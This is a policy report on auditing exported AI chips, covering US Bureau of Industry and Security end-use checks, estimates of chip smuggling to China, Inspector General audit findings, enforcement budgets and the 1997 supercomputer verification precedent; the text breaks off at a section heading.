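# Auditing advanced AI chips after export: verifying where they are, who holds them and how they are used

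## Why exported AI chips would need checking after delivery

Auditing AI chips after export means checking, in the country that imported them, that the chips are still at the declared place, that the declared company still holds them, and that their use stays within the terms of the sale. These chips are the processors that train and run large AI models. The United States treats them as dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses their export and enforces the export rules. Controls on the most powerful chips, aimed mainly at China, began with a BIS rule of October 7, 2022, which the agency tightened a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

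For many destinations, the seller needs a license, which BIS approves or denies before the chip ships. But BIS makes only a small number of checks abroad to find out what happens to the chip in the years after.

### From the designer to the data center

An advanced AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models that is powerful enough to fall under US export controls. Most of the chips in the smuggling cases are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. The H100 and the newer, faster B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, come up repeatedly.

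A manufacturer mounts several such chips in a server, a computer without a screen or keyboard, and a data center operator installs the servers in tall racks, sometimes thousands of them in one building. Nvidia also sells whole racks as single systems. According to a Bloomberg story that Fortune carried in May 2025, one such rack holds up to 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors and costs millions of dollars. An inspector who wants to count chips will therefore usually find them inside closed metal cases in somebody else's building.

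Nvidia designs its chips but doesn't manufacture them, and it often doesn't sell them directly to the company that will use them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described the route in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips, so American law enforcement can't easily reach them. The chips may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach the final buyer, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity.

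In the largest criminal case so far, US prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with steering $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a company that passed it on to China. According to the indictment, that company had nowhere to store or use all the servers it was buying. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of the hardware reached China in April and May 2025.

In export law, an *export* is the original shipment to a foreign country. A *reexport* sends the item from there to another country, and an *in-country transfer* gives it to a new holder within the same country. The *end user* is whoever finally holds or operates the item, and the *end use* is what they do with it. *Diversion* is moving an item to a place or holder, or putting it to a use, that its authorization does not allow. A cloud company in Malaysia that buys servers under a license in its own name diverts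 them by in-country transfer if it trucks them to an unapproved firm across town, and by reexport if it ships them to Shenzhen. It can also divert them without moving them, by letting a barred customer use them over a network.

### What a license leaves open

An applicant for a license declares who will receive the chips, where, and for what purpose. BIS can investigate the buyer and refuse the license. But its decision relies on what the buyer promises to do, and the buyer makes that promise when it has the most reason to look respectable. Later, the buyer may change owners, lose its customers or run short of money while holding chips that would sell for far more in China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists one order that cost about $50 million at the manufacturer's price and resold for $103 million. Selling export-controlled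 chips is legal inside China, so sellers there run little risk.

Some buyers intend to deceive from the start. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the two most likely routes for smuggling large volumes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud provider, order large volumes directly from server builders or chip makers, and ship out only some of the chips. A reviewer in Washington could examine the cloud provider closely and find a working business with real customers.

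Tao Burga of the think tank Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers, in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export. A visit soon after delivery would partly solve this problem by catching the crudest scheme, in which the chips never arrive at the declared address. The Supermicro allegations involve something close to that.

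A buyer who knows that inspectors will come only once can install the servers, show them, and sell them the following month. A *standing audit* is meant to prevent this. It recurs for as long as the chips are under export controls, and it is required of every holder, whether or not they are under suspicion. The known cases support a first visit more directly than they support repeat visits. The argument for repeat visits is mostly about incentives, and it gets stronger once first visits become routine and smugglers start to plan around them.

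### Which destinations need a license

As of December 2026, whether a sale needs a license depends on where the chips are going and where the buyer is headquartered.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), chips bound for BIS Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 need a license. Roughly, these groups cover countries that raise national security concerns, those that raise missile technology concerns, and those under a US arms embargo. The embargo group has more than 20 members, and Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, names China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan among them. Chips bound for Macau also need a license.

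On November 19, 2026, BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can name more countries. In these five countries, companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore stock a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one.

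The headquarters test applies wherever the buyer operates, so a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a license for advanced chips even in a country that is not on any list. That requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The November 2026 rule also extended licensing to data centers in any country that supply large amounts of computing power to such companies over a network.

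Chips that need a license can still be exported if BIS approves the application. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced BIS's presumption of denial for certain chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. The November rule formally scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced, so most of Europe can receive chips without a license unless the buyer or its customers trigger a license requirement.

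Until November 19, 2026, no destination-based license requirement applied to chips shipped to Malaysia or Singapore. Large stocks of chips without license conditions are therefore already in both countries, though sending them on to China without permission was illegal throughout. An audit programme that covered only newly licensed chips would miss all of these.

### How many chips reach China

CNAS made the first of the main public estimates of chip smuggling, covering 2024. Its evidence included reports by six news outlets, some describing sellers who relabeled shipments as tea or toys, and 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS then simulated two smuggling routes many times, each time drawing unknowns such as the number of front companies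 and the size of orders at random from plausible ranges. The estimates ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000.

Epoch AI estimated the total for 2024 and 2025 in two ways and combined the results. The first estimate started with indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 157,000 chips were diverted, and scaled that number up to account for undetected cases. The second looked at resale, following CNAS's method of multiplying the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year.

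Epoch also converts chips into H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power, because a newer chip does the work of several older ones. The roughly 80,000 chips it attributes to the Supermicro case count as 141,000 H100-equivalents, since about half are B200s. The table gives the medians that Epoch compiled, with 90 percent ranges in brackets. It includes an April 2025 estimate by Aqib Zakaria of the publication ChinaTalk.

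| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | Chips, total | H100-equivalents, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

CSET's figure of "over 450,000" chips for 2024 and 2025, which Tavenner credits only to "one estimate", fits Epoch's count of 466,000. ChinaTalk's similar figure of 452,000 measures computing power, and its count of chips is lower. If Epoch's median is right, smuggled hardware made up about a third of the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025.

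The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. For example, if reporters and prosecutors had found 100,000 diverted chips, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and a million at 10 percent. Epoch's model allows for any rate between those two and centers on 25 percent, a value based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. That research is a reasonable source for an estimate, but chip smuggling may be easier or harder to spot than a false tax return.

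Most of the allegations have also not been tested in court, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is the largest source of uncertainty after Supermicro. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's own staff had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch lists the difference of 50,000 as allegedly diverted, but its simulation allows for a true figure as low as zero. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

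The broad agreement among the three estimates is also less reassuring because they share a source. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch took its vendor numbers for that year from CNAS, so an error in the CNAS data would affect all three.

Trade records provide a check that doesn't depend on the CNAS model. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A gap this large is hard to dismiss, even though two countries' figures for the same trade often differ for mundane reasons and not every server contains controlled chips.

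Counts based on individual documents are far lower. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in all, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about half a year. C4ADS counted only chips that were explicitly named in the paperwork, and smugglers have a strong reason to avoid naming them. It considers its totals almost certainly too low.

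The evidence that smuggling is substantial is strong, but no particular estimate of its scale is well supported. All current estimates start from cases that somebody happened to notice. Audits that selected holders by rule would help, because checking a random sample of declared chips would show directly what share had gone missing.

### Nvidia's denial and its reversal

Nvidia, the company best placed to know whether its AI chips were being diverted, said for a long time that there was no sign of it. On May 17, 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg News in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025) reported his argument that the hardware was too large to smuggle easily, since a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons. Huang also said that customers knew the rules and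 monitored themselves.

The weight of a rack does little to prevent smuggling, because smugglers can ship it by freight. In a March 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, which the Senate Banking Committee published, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren argued that press reports available at the time already contradicted Huang's assurances.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. When its chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling chips, Huang answered, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In the published transcript, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), he goes on to say that Nvidia sells to computer companies, which sell to data centers and clouds, with "sources of leakages" along the path.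 In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he adds that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

When Warren pressed Huang on whether the earlier denial was dishonest, Huang replied, "It was not a lie" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

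Accounts of the hearing differ on when Huang learned of possible chip diversion. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed for diversion. If so, he knew of the investigation before the denial in Taipei. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he first became aware of possible diversion in 2025.

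Nvidia's own suspicions began with site visits, according to both reports. Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff look at some servers that were still in their boxes. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within weeks, in June 2025, but Megaspeed already had the hardware.

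## How the United States checks exported goods today

Nvidia's staff inspected Megaspeed, a customer, on Nvidia's own behalf. The US government has a separate procedure, the *end-use check*, in which an American official visits a foreign company that wants to buy controlled goods or has already received them. In a *pre-license check*, the official visits before export to check whether the buyer is a genuine business. In a *post-shipment verification*, the official visits after delivery to check whether the buyer can account for the goods and is using them as authorized.

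BIS uses this procedure for all kinds of dual-use goods. The best public evidence on how well it works comes from two audits that the Commerce Department's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, published in May and June 2026. Both show how BIS handles its existing checks, though neither deals specifically with AI chips.

### One verification from start to finish

Suppose an American manufacturer has shipped 200 servers to a data center operator in Malaysia. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026, "the May audit") describes the steps a check on those servers would follow.

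An *export compliance specialist*, an analyst at BIS, searches shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for shipments at high risk of diversion. BIS issues targeting priorities each year to guide the choice. Once a supervisor approves the check, the specialist asks the exporter for paperwork such as the license with its conditions, the invoice and the air waybill, and for pictures of the product if possible. BIS doesn't require these documents, but without them the person who visits the site has less to compare with the goods there.

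The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and BIS arranges the visit with the US embassy. The operator will therefore often know about the visit in advance.

The visitor is usually an *export control officer*, a BIS official stationed abroad. For countries outside the officers' areas, two special agents based in the United States travel out under what BIS calls the Sentinel program. On site, the officer looks for the servers, asks what they are doing, collects evidence such as photographs, and writes a trip report that recommends one of three ratings:

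- *Favorable* means that the company is using the goods in full compliance with the license and the export rules. In the example, all 200 servers are in place and doing the declared work.
- *Unfavorable* means that there are signs of a violation. The officer might learn that the operator has passed half the servers to another firm.
- *Unverified* means that the officer could not complete the check. The operator may have refused entry or stopped answering emails, or the officer may have been unable to find the company or establish what became of the servers.

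Back at BIS, the specialist enters the result in a case database, and a supervisor decides the final rating and closes the case. A favorable rating requires no further action. After either of the other ratings, the specialist must put the company on an internal watch list so that BIS examines its future license applications more closely. An unfavorable rating also calls for an investigative lead, a preliminary inquiry that can become a criminal or administrative case.

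Each check covers a single export transaction. BIS may select the same company again because of a later shipment, but the procedure doesn't schedule return visits to goods already checked. A check can also give a falsely favorable impression at the time, as in December 2025, when BIS was allegedly shown dummy servers.

### Verifications in China and Hong Kong

The June audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covered all 642 post-shipment verifications in the BIS database that the agency had approved for goods sent to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 (October 2019 to September 2024). Auditors examined whether BIS had carried out each check, closed it on time and followed up on bad results.

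Over the same five years, there were about 9.35 million US exports to China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications approved | Exports per verification (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 14,600 |

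Fewer than 642 visits were completed. The auditors found 99 cases still open, including 23 in which nobody had carried out the verification. The goods in those 23 cases were worth about $1.75 million in total, probably less than the price of one of Nvidia's largest rack systems. At BIS's request, the auditors blacked out the descriptions of the goods in the public version, so outsiders can't tell whether any were chips.

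In most of the other 76 cases, an officer had made the visit, but the specialist had not rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. BIS guidance gives the specialist ten days to do this after a favorable result and five after an unfavorable one. Half of the 76 cases had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two years.

The delays affected what BIS did next. In five cases specialists failed to open an investigative lead, and in 13 they failed to put Chinese parties with bad results on the watch list. BIS staff could therefore have reviewed a company's next license application without the extra scrutiny that an officer's finding should have triggered. After the auditors pointed out these omissions, BIS added the missing entries or opened leads.

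Managers learned about the overdue cases from the auditors. The database can't alert anyone to an overdue case, so supervisors had to open the records one by one, and BIS had no routine for following a verification from approval to closure. BIS doesn't plan to add alerts to the database because it intends to overhaul its computer systems. Until then, even a shared list of due dates would catch most such failures.

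Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, accepted both of the audit's recommendations. Supervisors are to monitor open verifications routinely and report on them to the head of enforcement. But he rejected the finding that BIS "has not taken adequate action" on China and Hong Kong. He argued that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement, and he attributed the weaknesses to the previous administration. His objection about scope is fair, because the auditors did not assess criminal investigations or seizures. The auditors replied that end-use checks are still BIS's primary means of verifying that nobody has diverted the goods. The period they examined began 15 months before the previous administration took office.

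Smuggled AI chips typically travel through third countries, so the audit's findings on follow-up matter more for chips than its findings on China. The audit does not estimate how likely BIS is to catch a reseller in Malaysia, but it does show that BIS lost track of about 15 percent of a fairly small caseload. A standing audit of exported chips would produce a much larger caseload.

### How specialists choose shipments and keep records

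The May audit dealt with a smuggling problem more like that of AI chips. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, BIS refused licenses for high-risk goods bound for Russia and Belarus, so its specialists looked mainly for goods that might reach them through other countries. BIS made 2,988 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and 676 primarily concerned Russia or Belarus. The auditors reviewed 157 of those and interviewed the eight specialists who had selected the checks.

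They found no common method of selection. Most of the specialists did not indicate that they used BIS's targeting priorities, and one was not familiar with them. One searched for transactions 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. None had carried out a risk assessment for the region they covered. The specialists worked through millions of shipping records with manual searches and spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

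The specialists also kept no record of the analysis behind their choices, so BIS can't determine why it checked one shipment and not another, or whether its selections did better than chance. The auditors concluded that BIS has no real ability to measure how much its checks contribute to compliance.

Records of the visits were also incomplete. For 111 of the 157 checks, the database lacked shipping documents or other evidence. When the auditors asked, specialists produced more documents for 79 of these, but for seven they found nothing, not even the trip report. Supervisors sometimes decided the final rating without seeing the officer's photographs or emails.

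The 157 checks are not representative of BIS's work as a whole. The auditors reviewed all 38 unfavorable and all 94 unverified results but only 25 of the 544 favorable ones, so the share of all checks with missing documents may differ from 71 percent. But BIS is most likely to need the evidence later for checks with bad results.

Follow-up had the same weaknesses as in China. Seven of the 38 unfavorable results never produced an investigative lead. Of the companies with unverified results, specialists left 15 off the watch list and added 19 only after the auditors asked about them. Adding one company took 706 days. BIS blamed a heavy workload at the height of the new sanctions. This is plausible, since Russia-related checks almost tripled from 174 in fiscal 2022 to 502 in fiscal 2023.

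But some of these problems are older than the war. In March 2020 the Inspector General reported that specialists used different selection methods and that some cases stayed open for years. BIS responded by writing guides, but the 2026 audit found that they contained instructions for entering data and little help with choosing shipments. BIS has again promised better procedures, along with training for specialists and supervisors.

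BIS defended its checks as effective, pointing out that almost 20 percent of those related to Russia and Belarus had ended in an unfavorable or unverified rating. The checks clearly found some problems, but 94 of those 132 results were unverified, meaning BIS had failed to establish where the goods were or whether the company was legitimate. And because specialists deliberately pick suspicious shipments to check, the failure rate can't be used to estimate how much diversion occurs in unchecked shipments.

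The auditors also recommended that BIS assess how many high-risk shipments it needs to check to reduce the risk effectively. BIS refused, arguing that the number depends on changing priorities and on whether officers can get access, and that an arbitrary target would push staff to rush. The worry about rushed visits is reasonable, but as the auditors replied, BIS already sets yearly targets for end-use checks in its performance plan. Because it refused, BIS has no public estimate of how many checks would be enough, for AI chips or any other goods.

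### A better measure of coverage

According to both audits, BIS checks less than 1 percent of exports by number. For China and Hong Kong the share was far below that, at about 0.007 percent, or one verification for every 14,600 exports.

In its response to the May audit, BIS rightly objected to this comparison. Most US exports are outside its jurisdiction, and many of the rest, such as farm products, pose no risk that would justify a visit. The share would rise if American farmers exported less grain, or if BIS made hundreds of easy visits to buyers of cheap electronics and checked no AI chips.

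Counting shipments is particularly unhelpful for AI chips because shipments vary widely in size and a few companies hold many of the chips. For example, thorough inspections of Megaspeed's sites alone would have covered a very large number of chips but hardly changed the percentage of exports checked.

Suppose a country has 100,000 controlled chips. Ten large data centers hold 90,000 of them, and 200 small buyers hold 50 each. In one year, inspectors visit all ten data centers and ten of the small buyers. With those 20 visits, they verify 90,500 chips, or 90.5 percent of the total. If the country imports 500,000 shipments of American goods that year, the measure used in the audits, which divides checks by shipments, would put coverage at 0.004 percent.

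A more useful figure would be the share of controlled chips that an inspector has confirmed, within the past year, to be at the declared place and with the declared holder. Weighting the chips by computing power would stop a thousand old ones from counting as much as a thousand new ones. Visits that ended in an unverified rating would not count, nor would favorable results more than a year old.

That figure would need to be reported with the share of holders visited. In the hypothetical country, inspectors visited only 20 of 210 holders, and shell companies that buy small lots for smuggling would mostly be among the 190 they missed. A programme that aimed only to maximize the number of chips covered would not inspect those companies.

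Neither audit contains figures of this kind. To calculate them, BIS would need to know how many controlled chips each country has and who holds them, but its shipping records don't track a chip after it changes hands abroad.

### Officers, yearly checks and budget

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) lists over 1,440 end-use checks, including pre-license checks, in 60 countries in the "last fiscal year", apparently fiscal 2024. This is the most recent yearly count. It is close to the average of about 1,500 a year for fiscal 2022 and 2023, so the programme had not grown much by then.

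In mid-2025 BIS had 12 officers abroad, in Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei. In November 2026 it introduced license requirements for five countries. Of these, Singapore had a resident officer in mid-2025, but Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil did not.

The overseas staff has since grown. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Kessler (2026) said 25 enforcement officials were stationed overseas, though that figure may include funded posts still to be filled. He requested funding to raise the number to 65. The table compares the last full set of figures before the increase with those for fiscal 2026 and the request for fiscal 2027.

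| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS budget | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Of which enforcement | $86 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 12 (mid-2025) | 25 | 65 |

If the 12 officers had made all 1,440 checks, each would have averaged 120 a year, or roughly one every two working days. At that pace, 25 officers could make 3,000 checks a year and 65 could make 7,800. These are upper limits for AI chips, because Sentinel agents and other officials made some of the checks, and verifying thousands of servers in a data center takes longer than looking at one machine tool.

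More officers would also create more work for others in the process. The failures that the auditors found in China cases were mostly in desk work, and investigators have to follow up on bad results. BIS agents were already handling an average of 23 cases each in 2025, while agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations typically had 6 to 10. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026) told a House subcommittee as head of BIS enforcement that its resources were "spread thin". BIS has requested 290 more enforcement agents and 57 further positions to generate leads and prosecute cases, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

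Congress has been willing to spend more on BIS, though not always as much as the agency requested. For fiscal 2026, BIS asked for $303 million and received $235 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*. The Inspector General noted that Congress had recently provided money specifically for more export control officers.

The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, in a party-line vote on May 13, according to Bloomberg Government's *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* states that the bill would give BIS the full $450 million requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its own draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and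 Justice, Science* (2026), on November 12. It would provide $414.2 million, $36 million less than the request but about 76 percent more than in fiscal 2026.

The House and Senate had not agreed on a full-year amount when the Senate draft came out. Congress had passed a stopgap on September 1 to fund the government through December 11, 2026 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Agencies normally spend at about the previous year's rate under such a measure. The BIS paragraph in the Senate draft sets no minimum number of officers abroad or end-use checks, so even the larger budget would not by itself guarantee more visits.

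## The supercomputer checks that Congress required in 1997

In 1997 Congress ordered the Commerce Department to visit every computer above a certain speed that American companies sold to about 50 countries, whether or not the sale seemed suspicious. This is the closest precedent for auditing AI chips by rule. Less than three years later, increases in the speed threshold had exempted most of the kinds of computers that prompted the law.

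### Safeguard plans and the Indian Cray

The American company Cray Research began selling supercomputers in the mid-1970s. The early machines were large and few, and they needed long-term support from the manufacturer. A buyer could therefore hardly acquire or use one in secret, according to *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998). After Japanese companies entered the market, the American and Japanese governments agreed in 1984 on a "Supercomputer Safeguard Plan" for sales to most other countries.

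India and the United States bargained over the conditions of a supercomputer sale in the 1980s. India wanted the machine to forecast the monsoon, but American officials worried that it could also help design nuclear weapons. The United States at first wanted Americans to operate the machine and make surprise inspections. India objected that this infringed its sovereignty, and the United States reportedly dropped both demands, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. In October 1987 India settled for a $20 million Cray XMP-14, a weaker model than it had requested, as the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported.

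*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the machine went to a weather forecasting center in New Delhi and stayed under direct American security until 1994. In 1992 the Times of India reported that the center had turned away engineers who wanted to run calculations for a combat aircraft and missiles. In a 1993 newspaper article by Stuart Auerbach, reposted as *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), Cray cited this as proof that the safeguards worked. The incident shows that the safeguards stopped people who asked openly, but not that they would have stopped someone who disguised a missile calculation as weather research.

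Auerbach describes a second sale that collapsed, of a $10 million Cray built for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials argued for two years over how to keep it from weapons work, and India withdrew in December 1992. By then the technology was so old that Cray couldn't find another buyer. India meanwhile developed the Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers and sold for $350,000. But the Param was not a full substitute. In 1996 India's main nuclear research center still wanted a Cray for high-speed work, even though it had parallel computers of its own.

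American regulations came to list up to 36 safeguard conditions. They included daily inspection of usage logs and quarterly audits by an independent consultant, according to *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of the Cox Report, in which a House select committee investigated China's acquisition of American technology. A later standard plan, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, sets out the buyer's duties in more detail. The buyer's security staff had to:

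- approve every user and monitor the computer's security around the clock;
- remove programs that did not fit the license;
- keep at least two years of usage records;
- block anyone from running programs remotely unless BIS had authorized it;
- admit American inspectors at short notice to examine the programs, logs and users.

These conditions went well beyond an ordinary end-use check, but the government did little to enforce them. By 1998 Commerce officials said they might once have reviewed computer logs but no longer did, and they had made no short-notice visits. They regarded monitoring as the exporter's job.

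### What the 1997 law required

The government measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In January 1996 it relaxed its export controls and sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licenses, and tier 2 needed them only for the fastest machines. Tier 3 comprised 50 countries of military or proliferation concern, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, faced a near-total embargo. In tier 3, sales to civilian buyers needed a license only above 7,000 MTOPS and sales to military buyers only above 2,000, and the exporter decided which kind of buyer it had.

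Exporters could easily get this wrong. In December 1996 a Hong Kong reseller for Sun Microsystems sold a computer to a Chinese state laboratory. Before delivery it changed hands again and went to a supposed college in Changsha. Chinese officials later told the US embassy that the college did not exist and that the real buyer was a company with military ties. Sun recovered the machine in November 1997. American computers had also turned up in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, and an IBM subsidiary later paid an $8.5 million fine over one such sale.

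Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998 (Public Law 105-85), which became law on November 18, 1997. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a buyer in a tier 3 country. If any of five agencies objected in writing within ten days, the sale needed a license.

Commerce had to carry out a post-shipment verification of each computer, licensed or not. It also had to send Congress a yearly list of every such export, with the destination, the intended user and use, and either the result of the check or a detailed explanation of why Commerce had not done one. The law set no deadline for the visit and did not require a second one, so it did not create a standing audit.

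### The first year of visits

Exporters shipped 390 covered computers in the first year, and Commerce had completed checks on 104 of them, or 27 percent, according to *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the congressional audit agency GAO, then called the General Accounting Office.

| Destination | Computers exported | Checks completed | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
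| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 14 other countries | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Commerce checked just over half of the computers outside China. Its agents usually traveled in pairs for two or three weeks at a time, and commercial officers at US embassies made other visits. Most of the remaining checks outside China were already planned or pending at an embassy.

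China refused visits on grounds of sovereignty until June 1998, when it agreed to an arrangement that allowed them. It still refused visits to the 105 computers that had arrived between the law's passage and that date. The arrangement also did not cover another 82 computers that arrived later without a Chinese end-user certificate, a government document about the buyer. American regulations did not require exporters to obtain the certificate until February 1999.

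China allowed only limited checks, even on computers with the right papers. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), a GAO official's testimony to the Senate, lists the terms. China treated American requests as non-binding and insisted that one of its own ministries carry out the check. American commercial staff could attend only by invitation. China decided whether and when a visit took place, and allowed none more than six months after the computer arrived. A buyer could therefore wait six months and then move the computer without risking an inspection. The Cox committee called the terms "wholly inadequate". The two governments made another agreement on visits in 2004.

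Commerce reported that all 104 completed checks were favorable. But another check suggested that a distributor had sold two computers to a military buyer. Because that check was still incomplete, the two computers counted as unverified and the success rate stayed at 100 percent.

The pre-sale review seems to have stopped more doubtful transactions than the visits uncovered. Exporters gave notice of 938 proposed sales between February 1998 and March 1999. Agencies objected to 101 of them, and only 16 of those had received a license by the time GAO reported. Some of the others had fallen through for ordinary reasons, such as a canceled order. Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had already received fast computers without a license.

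Commerce complained that the visits took agents away from investigations and would soon become impossible as computers got faster and cheaper. GAO was unconvinced because Commerce could not name any other check it had dropped for lack of staff and offered no analysis of when the task would become unmanageable. *HR 1962 IH*, a U.S. House bill, would have halted such exports until Commerce had finished its overdue checks, but the law as amended contains no such ban.

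This dispute was possible only because Commerce had to list every export and explain every missed visit. GAO could work out coverage for each country, which nobody outside the government can do for AI chips today.

### What the visits could show

Commerce told inspectors to record the computer's serial number, find out whether anyone had upgraded it, and ask who could access it remotely and why. The inspectors also had to judge whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site, which could be a sign of secret work.

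GAO thought such visits were useful for detecting and deterring the physical diversion of computers. But Johnson told the Senate that the visits, as Commerce traditionally made them, did not verify how the computers were used. Energy Department officials, whose laboratories ran some of the world's fastest computers, said that a user could easily conceal what a machine was doing. An expert could detect this by examining the machine's internal data, but that would be costly and intrusive. The Cox committee added that the inspectors had no specific computer training.

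GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) showed that the problem extended to dual-use goods in general. Over three years, Commerce had made 428 post-shipment checks in countries of concern, against nearly 7,700 approved exports. According to the Arms Control Association, GAO also found that inspectors often did not know the license conditions they were supposed to check, which more technical training would not have fixed.

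Engineers were already looking for ways to monitor use without a visit. The Cox committee described tags that would report an item's location by satellite, recorders modeled on an aircraft's black box, and "meltdown" software that the manufacturer would have to renew to keep a computer running. None of the computer safeguards had proved to be cheap, sensitive and hard to defeat at once.

### How the duty shrank

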